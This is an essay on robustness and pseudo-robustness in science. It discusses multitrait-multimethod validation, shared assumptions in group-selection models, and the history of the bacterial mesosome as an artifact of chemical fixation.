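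Many published tests did badly. In a 1937 study, Anderson measured hunger and thirst in animals with an activity wheel and with an obstruction box. In the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as repeated measurements of each (0.83 and 0.92). Thirst in the wheel correlated at only 0.33 with thirst in the box, about the same as with hunger in the box (0.35), so the wheel scores seem to reflect mostly how the animals behaved in wheels.

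Burwen and Campbell (1957) wanted to know whether people have a general attitude towards authority. In their interviews, attitudes to fathers correlated with attitudes to bosses at 0.64, but they correlated about as strongly (0.65) with attitudes to peers, who have no authority. The researchers also measured attitudes to bosses with a checklist, and the results correlated at −0.10 with those from the interviews. Campbell and Fiske found no evidence of a general attitude to authority in these data.

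They also considered methods that are not fully independent. A shared influence raises all the correlations between two methods, including those between different traits, so the useful figure is how far the same-trait correlations exceed the others. Comparing things that should not match can thus expose an error that agreement alone would hide, as it would have with the uniform globules of the 1820s.

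### Twelve models and some flour beetles

Wimsatt's main example of misleading agreement comes from the debate over group selection, which is evolution caused by some groups surviving or reproducing better than others. Darwin used the idea in 1871 to explain morality. He observed that a man gains little over the rest of his tribe by being moral, but that a tribe with many such men has a great advantage over other tribes (quoted in Wilson and Wilson 2008, *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*).

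The difficulty is that selfish individuals do better than altruists inside each group. For example, two groups might each have 100 animals, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second. In the first group, where animals get more help, each altruist leaves 2 offspring and each selfish animal leaves 2.2. In the second, the figures are 1 and 1.1. The proportion of altruists falls in both groups, from 80% to 78% and from 20% to 19%. Yet it rises in the population as a whole, from 50% to 58%, because the first group leaves 204 offspring and the second only 108. Altruism spreads if such differences between groups outweigh the losses within them.

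In 1966 the biologist George Williams argued that traits almost never evolve because they benefit the group. Most leading theorists agreed, and mathematical models seemed to confirm it. Michael Wade reviewed twelve of these models in 1978. All of them allowed group selection to happen, but in almost all of them it mattered only under extreme conditions that should be rare in nature.

Wade's own experiments with flour beetles gave a different result. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes one in which he repeatedly bred from the largest groups in one line and from the smallest in another. After nine rounds, the first line averaged 178 beetles per group and the second 20. According to Wimsatt, Wade also found that selection between groups could overpower opposing selection between individuals across a wide range of conditions. Because Wade chose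 which groups would reproduce, the experiments show that group selection can be strong but not how often it is that strong in the wild. The models had given little reason to expect such a response, so Wade re-examined them to find out why.

He found five simplifying assumptions that were common in the models, all biologically unrealistic and each strongly unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of the five, and five models made all of them. Wimsatt explains what is wrong with four:

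- Many modellers treated the trait as the product of one gene. Wade's experiments showed that both kinds of selection were acting on traits that involve many genes.
- They had individuals from different groups mix at random before forming new groups. In the example above, all the new groups would then start with about 58% altruists, and most of the difference between groups, on which group selection depends, would be gone after one generation.
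- They let groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced. If both groups in the example left the same number of offspring, the share of altruists would fall from 50% to about 48% instead of rising.
- They assumed that group selection and individual selection always pull in opposite directions, which Wimsatt considers untenable for traits that involve many genes.

Wilson and Wilson criticise the early models on related grounds. Modellers assumed that groups differ mainly through chance in who founds them, and that genes determine behaviour so directly that groups can differ in behaviour only as much as they differ in genes. Later modellers who dropped these assumptions found that group selection could be much stronger. In one simulation, animals signal when they are crowded, and some respond by having fewer young. Those that ignore the signal do better locally but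 tend to exhaust their food and die out, so the restrained ones persist.

Wilson and Wilson advocate group selection, though E. O. Wilson was among the sceptics Wimsatt listed in 1981. Other biologists still think it matters only under narrow conditions. Even if the sceptics are right, the twelve models are poor evidence, because no two were fully independent. Each made at least three of the same five false assumptions, so any two shared at least one. Five models made all five assumptions and the other seven made at least three, for a total of at least 46 out of a possible 60. On average, each assumption therefore appeared in at least nine models.

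Levins wanted modellers to keep the realistic biology and vary the simplifications, because a result that survives many different simplifications probably does not depend on any of them. But the simplifications that determined the answer hardly varied across the group selection models.

### Why pseudo-robustness is hard to notice

Wimsatt used the term "pseudorobustness" for this kind of agreement, in which methods look independent but share a source of error. His reasoning about the cause resembles Hacking's argument from coincidence. Different biologists built the models, and some of them were sympathetic to group selection. It was very unlikely that they had all just happened to choose assumptions that counted against it, so Wimsatt looked for a common cause.

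Wimsatt traced the modellers' shared assumptions to their heuristics, the rules of thumb that scientists use when exact methods would take too much time or information. A heuristic usually works, but its errors are systematic, so two people who use the same one tend to go wrong in the same direction. Biologists were used to explaining a group by studying its members, which led them to treat the group as a collection of individuals and to oversimplify those individuals' surroundings. Wilson and Wilson say modellers adopted one assumption, a direct link from genes to behaviour, mainly to make the mathematics easier. Both causes may have been at work, and either would have affected sceptics and sympathisers alike.

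The problem would have been hard to find by reviewing the models, because most of their other assumptions differed and the shared ones were familiar. Random mating within a population, for instance, is a standard simplification in genetics that few readers would question. Wimsatt adds that one heuristic can hide the bias of another, and that good investigators can miss a failure of independence for a long time.

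In his later commentary, which Soler and colleagues publish with the 1981 paper, Wimsatt recommends checking assumptions at more than one level of organisation. The models show how this can work. Biologists would immediately object to the suggestion that individual animals differ in lifespan but never in fertility, because they have known since Darwin's time that differences in fertility matter more. The same assumption about groups went almost unnoticed. Similarly, mixing all the groups together before forming new ones amounts to a strong form of blending inheritance, in which offspring are an average of their parents, and R. A. Fisher showed in 1930 that blending effectively stops evolution.

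This check works when the shared assumption has a counterpart at another level. Otherwise the most direct method is Wade's, listing each model's assumptions and counting how many the models share. But he had no strong incentive to make the list until his beetle experiments contradicted the models.

### Whether agreement among models is evidence at all

Some philosophers go further than Wimsatt and argue, as Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober did in 1993, that agreement among models would not be evidence about the world even if the models were independent. A modeller can derive the same result from ten models without observing anything, so the agreement seems to be evidence only about the models.

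Eronen thinks this objection applies to only one kind of robustness. Levins was concerned with deriving a result from several models, while Wimsatt was mainly concerned with detecting or measuring a thing in several ways. Wimsatt's kind involves several observations, so the charge of having none does not apply to it. Eronen doubts that models of the same system, built on the same main assumptions, are independent enough to count as several ways of detecting something.

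Nancy Cartwright had raised a different objection in 1991, which Dethier discusses in *The Unity of Robustness*. Two thermometers can both be right, but rival models of one phenomenon often contradict each other, so at most one can be right. She called them "different ways of doing the same thing". Levins's proposal suggests a reply. The models' simplifications are supposed to contradict each other, because a result that follows from all of them is unlikely to depend on any one. Nobody needs to believe that any of the models is true in every detail.

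Dethier argues that models and experiments don't need separate treatment. To find out how fast an object will be moving after falling for one second, someone could drop one and point a radar gun at it, or calculate the speed with a model of gravity. Either way, a well-made tool gives them a reason to believe that the speed is about 10 metres per second. Astronomers also use models of the solar system to date ancient eclipses, and historians are right to believe those dates. If a single model's result can be evidence, Dethier argues, agreement among models should count in the same way as agreement among instruments. How much it counts depends on how much more likely the agreement is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

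Orzack and Sober could answer that a model only draws out the consequences of what its makers already knew, so it provides no new evidence. Dethier replies that this makes little difference in practice, since people do not see all the consequences of what they know, and learning a new one can reasonably change their minds. Others object that models contain assumptions known to be false. Dethier answers that this is true of nearly all scientific models, and that a good record of predictions can justify trusting a model anyway.

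Dethier's account also gives a sensible verdict on group selection without ruling out models in general. Modellers who let groups differ only in how long they last, and who mix the groups together every generation, will usually find group selection weak whether or not it is weak in nature, so their agreement is nearly worthless as evidence. Agreement among models of eclipses is better evidence because astronomers have checked the models' assumptions against centuries of observations.

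Orzack and Sober are still right that a model gets its information about the world from its assumptions. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, whose work on economic models Eronen describes, accept a version of this. Economists have many models of why businesses cluster in cities. The models make different unrealistic assumptions, about transport costs for example, but they agree that clustering occurs when large-scale production is much cheaper, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap. On their view, this agreement shows that the conclusion does not depend on the unrealistic assumptions. The assumptions that all the models share still need separate evidence.

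Measurements can share assumptions too, as Anderson's activity wheel and the imaginary chemical in the shared-fault example show. But a measurement depends on the thing it measures, so it can give a result that no one built into it. Wade's beetles could have failed to respond to selection between groups, and the twelve models would have given the same answers either way.

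## The bacterial mesosome, 1953 to 1968: how an artifact gained support

In the 1950s and 1960s, nearly all pictures of the inside of a bacterium came from cells soaked in osmium tetroxide, and many of them showed mesosomes. Osmium tetroxide was close to the imaginary chemical that creates the same false structure in every preparation. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen wrote about the episode in 1993. According to the summary in Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994), electron microscopists spent 15 years treating pictures from a variety of techniques as evidence for mesosomes before they concluded that the techniques had produced the mesosomes.

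### One body, three names

In the early 1950s, electron microscopists knew bacteria mainly from the outside. Nanninga describes the usual method, shadowcasting, in which the microscopist evaporates a metal such as platinum onto a whole cell at an angle. The metal leaves a bare "shadow" behind anything that sticks up, which makes details such as flagella, the threads bacteria swim with, easy to see. But shadowcasting doesn't show the interior, and biologists knew very little about whether bacteria had a membrane around their DNA, or mitochondria, the compartments in which animal and plant cells use oxygen to release energy.

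In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier published images of thin sections of dividing *Bacillus cereus*, a soil bacterium, and described structures they called peripheral bodies. Later researchers usually found these bodies on the inner rim of a new cross-wall, the partition that grows inward from the sides of a dividing cell and divides it in two.

In 1958 Antoinette Ryter and Eduard Kellenberger published a fixation procedure that Nanninga calls a breakthrough because it gave reproducible images. The cells sit for hours in buffered osmium tetroxide and then in a solution of a uranium salt. Microscopists used the procedure so much that they called it R-K fixation. Ryter and Kellenberger had designed it for the DNA of growing bacteria, which was the subject of their paper. Reproducible images were a real advance, but a fixative that damaged every cell in the same way would also produce them.

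In 1960 Philip Fitz-James, a Canadian bacteriologist, described a membranous body in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* and named it the mesosome, from the Greek for "middle body". Woutera van Iterson, who headed the Amsterdam laboratory where Nanninga later worked, reported similar bodies in a third species in *Some Features of a Remarkable Organelle in Bacillus subtilis* (1961). She called them chondrioids because she supposed they were the bacterial version of mitochondria.

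The names "peripheral body" and "mesosome" describe only the structure's location, much as "dense body" describes only its appearance in an electron microscope. "Chondrioid" includes a guess about its function. Because "mesosome" became the usual name, later doubts about that guess did not automatically become doubts about whether the structure existed.

The bodies also varied in location and structure. Van Iterson found some in the area that holds the DNA and others touching the cell wall. Some were concentric layers of membrane and others were clusters of small vesicles. They might have been one organelle (a compartment with its own job) in several states, or membrane that had come loose and crumpled in different ways as the cells died. Fixation is known to produce concentric whorls of membrane. More sections of fixed cells could not have shown which explanation was right.

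### Respiration and wall-building

Bacteria use oxygen much as mitochondria do, so they must keep similar enzymes somewhere. van Iterson and Leene (1964), in *A Cytochemical Localization of Reductive Sites in a Gram-Positive Bacterium*, began from a disagreement about where these enzymes were. Stuart Mudd had argued that bacteria contained particles that served as mitochondria, while Claes Weibull had recovered important respiratory enzymes from the cell membrane, together with some granular material. (Gram-positive bacteria, including all *Bacillus* species, have a thick wall that holds a violet dye.)

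To find the enzymes in whole cells, van Iterson and Leene added potassium tellurite to the medium in which *B. subtilis* was growing. Living cells pass electrons to tellurite and turn it into a product that blocks the electron beam. If the product stays where it forms, dark deposits mark where the cell is doing this chemistry. The deposits lay on or in the membranes of the mesosomes and in thin rods at the edge of the cell, possibly the points where flagella emerge. The cell membrane hardly darkened. Van Iterson and Leene wrote that the mesosomes "may possibly be regarded as the mitochondrial equivalents" in such bacteria. The title of another paper they published that year, *The Chondrioids (Mitochondrial Equivalents) of Bacteria*, omits the "possibly".

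Staining for a chemical activity is better evidence of function than position is, but the tellurite result didn't fit Weibull's. He had found the enzymes in the cell membrane, where the tellurite left almost no deposit. Perhaps breaking the cells open had mixed mesosomes into his membrane fraction, or perhaps the dark product had collected away from where it formed. The pictures could not show which had happened. Biologists now place the respiratory enzymes of bacteria in the cell membrane, as Weibull's result suggested. If the mesosomes formed from that membrane when the cells were fixed, some of the deposit may have moved with it.

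Van Iterson had proposed another function in 1961. The bodies often sat on the rim of a growing cross-wall, so she thought that the ones attached to walls helped to build them. The position suggests such a role, but the membrane is already folding inward there, so a fixative might also pull it loose easily. Fitz-James connected the membrane with growth and with the formation of spores, the dormant cells that *Bacillus* makes when food runs out. In 1966 Wolstenholme, Vermeulen and Venema published evidence for a role in genetic transformation, in which a bacterium takes up DNA from its surroundings.

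### Separating the chromosomes

The proposal that attracted most interest concerned the cell's own DNA. When an animal cell divides, a spindle of protein fibres pulls the copied chromosomes into the two daughter cells. Nobody had found a spindle in bacteria, yet each daughter reliably gets a chromosome. In 1963 François Jacob, Sydney Brenner and François Cuzin suggested that the growing cell surface separates them. Nanninga sets out their model, which works as follows:

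1. The chromosome, a closed loop of DNA, attaches to the cell surface on a ring around the middle of the cell. A plasmid, a much smaller loop that copies itself separately, attaches to the same ring.
2. The cell surface transmits a signal to the loops, which starts the copying.
3. When the copying is complete, each loop and its copy are attached side by side.
4. New membrane grows between the two attachment points and gradually pushes them apart.

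Suppose a cell 2 micrometres long doubles in length before it divides, and all the new surface forms between two attachment points at its middle. Those points end up 2 micrometres apart and 1 micrometre from either end, which is the exact middle of each future daughter. Each daughter then starts with its chromosome attached where its mother's was. If the surface grew evenly all over instead, two points that started 0.05 micrometres apart would be only 0.1 micrometres apart when the cell divided. The model therefore works only if growth happens in a narrow zone, which experimenters can test.

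Jacob, Brenner and Cuzin's model did not survive later tests. Nanninga's group gave *Escherichia coli* short pulses of a radioactive ingredient of the cell wall, tracked it by electron microscopy, and found that zonal growth could not be separating the DNA. In 1972 Singer and Nicolson's fluid mosaic model described membranes as sheets in which molecules drift about, and a fluid sheet is poorly suited to pushing DNA apart. Woldringh (2023), in *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, recalls measuring *E. coli* DNA in thin sections and finding that copying and separation go on together, whereas the model had copying finish first. In the mid-1960s, though, the model was an attractive explanation of how bacteria separate their DNA.

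The model required only that DNA be attached to the membrane, so it did not strictly need mesosomes. But pictures of *B. subtilis* made the attachment much easier to believe, because they showed extensive membranes inside the cell that appeared to grow in from the cell membrane and touch the nucleoid, the region where the DNA lies.

Ryter examined this contact by cutting cells into consecutive slices and following each structure from one slice to the next. A single slice can't show whether a mesosome that touches the nucleoid also joins the cell membrane, because the join may be in the next slice. In the scheme she based on these serial sections, a mesosome ties the nucleoid to the cell membrane. The mesosome then divides in two, and the two nucleoids separate.

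Serial sections show well how things are arranged in a fixed cell, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of the scheme. A cell can be fixed only once, so researchers inferred that mesosomes divide by putting different dead cells in order, some with one mesosome and some with two. Longer cells might have had two because they had more membrane for the fixative to disturb. All the sections of a cell went through the same fixation, so cutting more of them could not show what fixation had done.

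Contact between the membrane and the nucleoid is also weaker evidence of attachment than it seems. In a cell 0.8 micrometres wide whose nucleoid fills the middle 0.5 micrometres (illustrative round figures), the gap on either side is 0.15 micrometres. Any membrane that folds inward further than that will touch the nucleoid, whether or not the two are attached.

*E. coli* has no mesosomes like those of *B. subtilis*, so Ryter and her colleagues took its DNA to be attached directly to the membrane. Woldringh remembers van Iterson seeing confirmation of the same model in sections of *E. coli* where threads of DNA ran through the cell towards the membrane. Those cells had undergone R-K fixation, and Woldringh describes the threads as aggregated. Van Iterson thus counted both DNA touching a mesosome in one species and DNA reaching the membrane without one in another as support for a single idea.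 That is reasonable if the idea is about membranes, but it means the model's success was never much evidence for mesosomes, even when it seemed to be.

### Other ways of finding mesosomes

By the late 1960s, microscopists had seen mesosomes in several species of bacteria, so a fault in one culture was unlikely to be the cause. Laboratories had also begun to use a second fixative, glutaraldehyde, which acts quite differently from osmium tetroxide, and mesosomes appeared with it too. However, glutaraldehyde alone leaves membranes faint in the electron microscope, so microscopists usually followed it with osmium.

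Biochemists tried to isolate mesosomes from the cell. They used the enzyme lysozyme to digest the walls of Gram-positive bacteria in a strong sugar solution, which kept the exposed cells from bursting. As the walls dissolved, small membrane vesicles came out, which the biochemists took to be expelled mesosomes. They removed the cells in a centrifuge, then spun the remaining liquid faster to collect the vesicles. They could then compare the chemistry of the vesicles with that of the cell membrane, but laboratories disagreed about whether the vesicles were rich in respiratory enzymes.

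The enzyme catalase linked centrifuged material to the peroxisomes seen in micrographs, but mesosomal vesicles had no such marker. Almost any bacterium that loses its wall sheds some membrane, so collecting vesicles is weak evidence that they were inside the cell beforehand. Biochemists identified them as mesosomes largely because fixed sections had led them to expect mesosomes.

Freeze-etching offered the best chance of independent evidence because it can be done without any chemical fixative. In this form of freeze-fracture, the microscopist lets a little ice evaporate from the broken surface before coating it with metal. Nanninga (1968), in *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis After Freeze-Etching*, used it both on directly frozen cells and on cells first fixed in osmium tetroxide.

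In these replicas, one face of the cell membrane had many granules and short strands about 5 nanometres across, and the other had a few scattered particles. The membrane around the mesosomes had blunt bumps on one face and nothing on the other. This difference seemed to show that mesosomes had their own kind of membrane, as one would expect of a distinct organelle.

At that time, Nanninga still followed Moor and Mühlethaler in taking the two faces to be the outer and inner surfaces of the membrane. If Branton was right that the break splits the membrane, the granules are embedded inside it. Biologists now think most of them are proteins. A mesosome membrane with few granules would then contain little protein, which is odd for a substitute mitochondrion. Other researchers had reported stalked particles on bacterial membranes surrounded by a heavy-metal stain. Similar particles cover the inner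 membranes of mitochondria, so finding them would have supported the case for chondrioids. Nanninga found none on any membrane, though a replica of a split membrane might not show them even if they were there.

The 1968 results seem to conflict with Nanninga's later recollection that mesosomes could not be seen in frozen cells unless the cells had first been fixed. He started using the technique around 1967 and writes that he "eventually" reached that conclusion. Most likely he first accepted some membranes in unfixed cells as mesosomes and changed his mind after seeing more of them. His 1968 paper still added to the evidence for mesosomes.

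Other freeze-etching work on *B. subtilis* from the same year followed freeze-dried cells as they started to grow again. At first, many vesicles were embedded in the cell membrane or attached to it. As growth went on, the vesicles became rarer and layered membranes began to appear. A microscopist who already believed in mesosomes could interpret this as an organelle developing, but because freeze-drying can damage cells, the early vesicles could equally be signs of damage that the cells were repairing.

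### What the methods shared

The evidence came from several methods, but they were not fully independent. The table shows what each line of evidence had in common with the others and whether microscopists could have recognized the overlap at the time.

| Evidence | What it shared with other evidence | Visible by 1968? |
|---|---|---|
| Thin sections of several species | Osmium tetroxide, often in the R-K procedure | Yes, in the published methods |
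| Glutaraldehyde fixation | Osmium tetroxide as a second step | Yes |
| Tellurite staining | Osmium tetroxide, and a salt that is toxic to bacteria | Yes for osmium; the effect of toxic agents on membranes became clear later |
| Serial sections showing contact with DNA | Osmium tetroxide | Yes, and freeze-etching had begun to show that it mattered |
| Isolated vesicles | Stress to the membrane, from removing the wall | The handling was obvious, but its link to the other methods was not |
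| Freeze-etching | Glycerol, or stress from freeze-drying | The handling was obvious, but its effect on membranes was not |

Everyone who published a section knew it had been treated with osmium tetroxide, but they did not know that osmium could make mesosomes. They had a fair reason not to suspect it, because osmium preserved other membranes well. In 1968, Nanninga was surprised by how well bacterial membranes survived osmium when he froze and broke the fixed cells. Direct evidence against osmium came only after 1968, first from Nanninga's comparison of frozen cells with and without it. Later, Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983), in *Electron Microscopy of Frozen-Hydrated Bacteria*, confirmed that mesosomes are artifacts and found that they appear in large numbers during osmium fixation.

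The 1968 replicas already contained one warning, because directly frozen cells showed no clear boundary between the nucleoid and the rest of the cell. Only some of the osmium-fixed preparations had one, and those were the preparations in which Nanninga could see mesosomes lying close to the nucleoid. Ryter's sections and Nanninga's replicas therefore matched on the contact only where both researchers had used osmium. Nanninga (1969), in *Preservation of the Ultrastructure of Bacillus subtilis by Chemical Fixation*, then used freeze-etching to check the R-K procedure one step at a time. Each step produced a strong contrast between the nucleoid and its surroundings, and the DNA fibres came out fine or clumped depending on the quality of the fixation. The nucleoid is certainly real, because bacteria have DNA that must occupy some part of the cell. But its sharp outline, which made contact with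 a mesosome easy to see, owed much to the fixative. Ice crystals may also have blurred the outline in the frozen cells, which Woldringh thinks is the likely reason why *E. coli* nucleoids were sometimes invisible in them.

Microscopists commonly grew bacteria in glycerol, an antifreeze, before freeze-etching. Papers could correctly call these cells "unfixed", but the cells had spent hours in a substance that changes how water moves across their membranes. Although readers of the methods would have known about the glycerol, they could easily overlook it as a possible cause of an artifact because its purpose was to prevent one.

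Stress was the hardest of the shared factors to notice, because it came from a different source each time. Tellurite poisons cells, lysozyme strips off their walls, and freeze-drying removes their water. The three procedures share no reagent, but all of them can disturb the cell membrane. Later work on antibacterial agents makes such disturbance a plausible cause of mesosomes. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* compared *B. subtilis* grown for 12 hours with and without diaphorin, a toxin from a bacterium that lives in a citrus pest. The treated cells often contained mesosome-like membranes, and a few were full of them, while the untreated cells had no conspicuous ones. Researchers have reported similar membranes after treatment with antibiotics and with antimicrobial peptides, which are small proteins that attack bacteria.

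Those experiments still used chemical fixation, so they do not show that damaged cells would contain mesosomes without it. They do suggest that quite different treatments before fixation can lead to the same false structure if each one damages the membrane. A list of shared reagents, like the one Wade made for the assumptions in the group selection models, would have included osmium but probably not membrane damage.

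## The bacterial mesosome, 1969 to the present: how it came to be rejected

*Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (Higgins and Daneo-Moore, 1974) lists the functions biologists had proposed for mesosomes: energy production, copying and separating DNA, secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation, nitrification and spore formation. Most of these proposals relied on where mesosomes lay and how many a cell had at a particular stage. Nobody had found an enzyme that occurred only in mesosomes. So if the number of mesosomes depended on how the microscopist had prepared the cells, that would weaken the evidence for their functions as well as the evidence that they existed.

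### Nanninga's comparison

In 1971 Nanninga published a comparison of unfixed *B. subtilis* cells with cells fixed in osmium tetroxide, all prepared by freeze-fracture. He used two freeze-fracture devices, so a quirk of one machine was unlikely to explain the result, and he worked both with and without glycerol. In each case he looked through several hundred cells. Mesosomes were easy to find in the fixed cells but few and small in the unfixed ones.

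The large number of cells matters because a fracture passes through a cell at one level and can miss a mesosome. If a fracture had a one in five chance of exposing a mesosome, ten cells would show none about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), even if every cell had one. Three hundred cells should show about sixty.

Nanninga offered two explanations for the difference. Living cells might contain mesosomes that need chemical fixation to stabilise them, in which case the unfixed replicas were misleading. Or young cells might have none, and fixation might make them form by affecting the membrane's metabolism. Both explanations imply what he found, many mesosomes in fixed cells and few in unfixed ones, so the counts could not favour either. Freezing can also damage cells, and in 1971 nobody could rule out that it had hidden or destroyed a delicate structure in the unfixed ones.

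Nanninga recalls that his results met disbelief, and sometimes outspoken hostility, at conferences. He ended the 1971 paper by advising only "some care" in drawing conclusions about how mesosomes look in chemically fixed cells. He now says that he was softening his real opinion, and that the paper's diagram left no doubt about it. Woldringh, then a doctoral student in the same laboratory, remembers "emotional and unsolvable discussions" about the micrographs. The head of the laboratory, van Iterson, had proposed that mesosomes were the bacterial version of mitochondria. Both accounts date from about fifty years later, but "unsolvable" is fair, because the micrographs fitted either reading.

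### A count that seemed to save the mesosome

Despite Nanninga's mild ending, Higgins and Daneo-Moore, at Temple University in Philadelphia, understood him to doubt whether mesosomes existed at all. They tested his idea on *Streptococcus faecalis*, whose mesosome looks in sections like a bag of membranes hanging by a stalk from the cross-wall. They examined cells that had broken lengthwise near the middle, usually at least 50 for each treatment, and counted how many showed a mesosome in the cytoplasm.

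| Treatment before freezing | Without glycerol | With 20% glycerol |
|---|---|---|
| None, frozen directly | 2% | not tested |
| None, spun down at 37 °C | 2% | 27% |
| Poured over ice, spun down at 5 °C | 6% | 50% |
| Swirled in an ice bath, spun down at 5 °C | 13% | not tested |
| Chloramphenicol (an antibiotic) for 15 minutes | 15% | not tested |
| Glutaraldehyde | 72% | 63% |
| Osmium tetroxide, best fractures | 65% | 55% |

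The difference that Nanninga had seen in *B. subtilis* therefore also appeared in a second genus, and was now quantified. Thin sections of fixed cells gave similar figures, 78% after glutaraldehyde and 66–68% after osmium. This agreement shows that freeze-fracture can reveal mesosomes, so the 2% figure was not due to a general inability to detect them. The agreement is not evidence that living cells have mesosomes, because the cells examined by both techniques had already been fixed.

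The 65% figure for osmium needs some caution because it comes from the best fractures. Higgins and Daneo-Moore report that osmium-fixed cells usually broke badly and that most experiments gave only 8–14%. They excluded fractures with a smeared or streaked cytoplasm, where they rarely saw mesosomes. Smearing probably does hide detail, but the exclusion is a concern because it ties the standard for a good picture so closely to the thing being counted.

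They then tested whether fixation made mesosomes by upsetting the cell's metabolism. In earlier work, they had found that mesosomes grew when a drug stopped protein synthesis but DNA synthesis continued, so a fixative that shut down some processes before others might have the same effect. They grew cells with radioactive ingredients of DNA, RNA and protein, added fixative, and measured the radioactivity in the cells' large molecules 30 minutes later. An untreated culture at that temperature would have gained about 24%, judging from its doubling time. In the fixed cells, DNA and protein stayed within 12% of their starting values, and RNA stayed level or fell. Radioactive glycerol, which cells build into membrane lipids, gave a similar result, except for a rise after osmium treatment, which they attributed to glycerol sticking to the cells.

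This is good evidence that fixed cells do not grow new membrane. But a mesosome could also form without any synthesis, if the fixative makes existing membrane come loose and fold. Nanninga had worded his suggestion in terms of metabolism, and the experiment tested it in those terms, so it did not rule out this simpler possibility.

### Why the unfixed cells might have hidden their mesosomes

Higgins and Daneo-Moore still had to explain why so few unfixed cells showed mesosomes. They proposed that the mesosomes were there, but that most had fractured straight across, which makes them hard to tell from the surrounding cytoplasm. On their account, fixation made mesosomes fracture along the surface instead, leaving a curved face that stands out in the replica.

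The account works fairly well for glutaraldehyde, since most mesosomes showed surface fractures after that treatment. After osmium, mesosomes often broke across but were still visible as onion-like layered bodies. Higgins and Daneo-Moore suggested that osmium might reorganise the membrane, making cross-fractured mesosomes visible. This suggestion concedes a good deal to Nanninga, since a fixative that reorganises membrane might also produce the structure. They also found that neither glutaraldehyde nor glycerol changed how often the ordinary cell membrane broke along its surface, so they had to assume, with only limited chemical evidence, that the mesosome's membrane responded differently.

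Their best evidence came from glycerol, which is not a fixative. Half of the chilled cells that received it showed mesosomes, mostly attached to the cross-wall, as in fixed cells. The researchers concluded that mesosomes exist in unfixed cells and can be seen without chemical fixation.

But 20% glycerol is a harsh treatment. At more than two moles per litre, it draws water out of a cell until enough glycerol has entered to balance it. Chilling also affects cells. Higgins and Daneo-Moore often saw mesosomes in chilled cells pushed out into the space between the membrane and the wall, and when they chilled cells before fixing and sectioning them, the share with mesosomes fell from 70% to 50%. In their table, the share of cells with mesosomes can be read as rising with the harshness of the treatment: 2% when frozen directly, 6–13% after chilling, 27% with warm glycerol and 50% with cold glycerol.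 With about 50 cells per treatment, 2% is a single cell, so the differences among the low figures mean little. The rise to 27% and 50% is much too large to be chance, but we would expect it whether glycerol revealed mesosomes or produced them. Nanninga had not seen a comparable increase in *B. subtilis*.

The matching location is also weaker evidence than it seems. Skaer found the same arrangement of dots in the same platelet, whereas Higgins and Daneo-Moore compared different cells. They found mesosomes most often at the cross-wall, where the infolding membrane may be easy to disturb, and next most often at the ends of the cell.

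They also argued that mesosomes seemed to be a real part of the cell's physiology, because they grew or shrank depending on which kind of synthesis a drug had stopped. Chloramphenicol raised the average area of mesosome in a section by about 85% in glutaraldehyde-fixed cells and roughly doubled it in osmium-fixed cells. But an artifact can also depend on the condition of the cell. The work on mouse cortex showed that glutaraldehyde flattens the vesicles at only one type of synapse, and that flattening is still an artifact. A bacterium with more membrane than usual, or a weaker membrane, could respond more strongly to the same fixative.

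In 1974 Fooke-Achterrath and colleagues took a middle position. Working on *Staphylococcus aureus*, they accepted small bodies at the edge of the cell as real but treated the large central ones as products of technique, which they called "technikosomes". If they were right, better preservation should still leave the small bodies visible.

### Sections of frozen cells

One of two later approaches to the problem was to vary the fixation. According to Nanninga, Manuel Silva's group did extensive microscopy and biochemistry in 1976 to study how chemical fixation changed mesosome structure. The group found large, elaborate mesosomes after the weak osmium solution used at the start of the R-K procedure, and none when a uranium salt was the first fixative. If living cells had mesosomes, it is hard to see why a fixative that kept the rest of the membrane in place would remove all of them.

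The other approach was to avoid fracturing the cells. If mesosomes in unfixed cells were invisible only because the fracture ran across them, thin sections, which show membranes edge-on, should reveal them. In 1981 Ebersold and colleagues froze bacteria rapidly, replaced the ice by freeze substitution, and cut thin sections. They found no mesosomes and described them as artifacts that depended on the method. Substitution fluids often contain osmium tetroxide too, so the artifact seems to form only when osmium, or some other disturbance, acts on a membrane that is still fluid.

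In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, Dubochet and colleagues also did without the solvent, resin and stain by cutting sections of glassy frozen bacteria and photographing them while still frozen. The knife damages frozen material severely, but the damage always follows the direction of cutting, so they could recognise it and allow for it. They could resolve the layers of the cell's envelope to about 3 nanometres, much finer than a mesosome. Mesosomes appeared in large numbers only when the procedure included osmium.

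The only substance they added to the living cells was glucose, to prevent freezing damage. If it affected the membrane at all, it would more likely have created mesosomes than removed them. Its use therefore makes their absence more convincing, though a sceptic might be wary of it after the experience with glycerol.

Higgins and Daneo-Moore's explanation cannot account for these sections, because nothing had fractured. It remained possible that freezing destroys mesosomes within milliseconds while leaving every other membrane intact, but no one had shown anything like this, and by then there was a more plausible account of how mesosomes formed.

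### How a slow fixative could fold a membrane

Pressure inside a living *Bacillus* holds its membrane flat against the wall. Osmium tetroxide makes the membrane leaky, as Woldringh notes, so ions and water can escape and the pressure drops. The contents then shrink, but the amount of membrane stays about the same, so the excess moves inward, where it can roll up into layers or pinch off as vesicles. This continues until the fixative has immobilised everything, and the microscopist sees the membrane in the shape it has reached by then.

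By a rough calculation, a small loss of cell volume would free enough membrane to form vesicles. A rod-shaped cell 2 micrometres long and 0.8 wide has about 5 square micrometres of membrane. If its contents shrink by 10% and keep their shape, enclosing them takes about 7% less membrane. That leaves roughly a third of a square micrometre spare, enough for about forty vesicles 50 nanometres across.

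Lipids also have plenty of time to move before the main fixation. In a fluid membrane, a lipid molecule typically moves about two micrometres in a second, which is the length of this cell. Higgins and Daneo-Moore left their cells in dilute osmium for 30 to 90 minutes before the main fixation. Rapid freezing takes perhaps five milliseconds, in which the same molecule would move about 0.14 micrometres.

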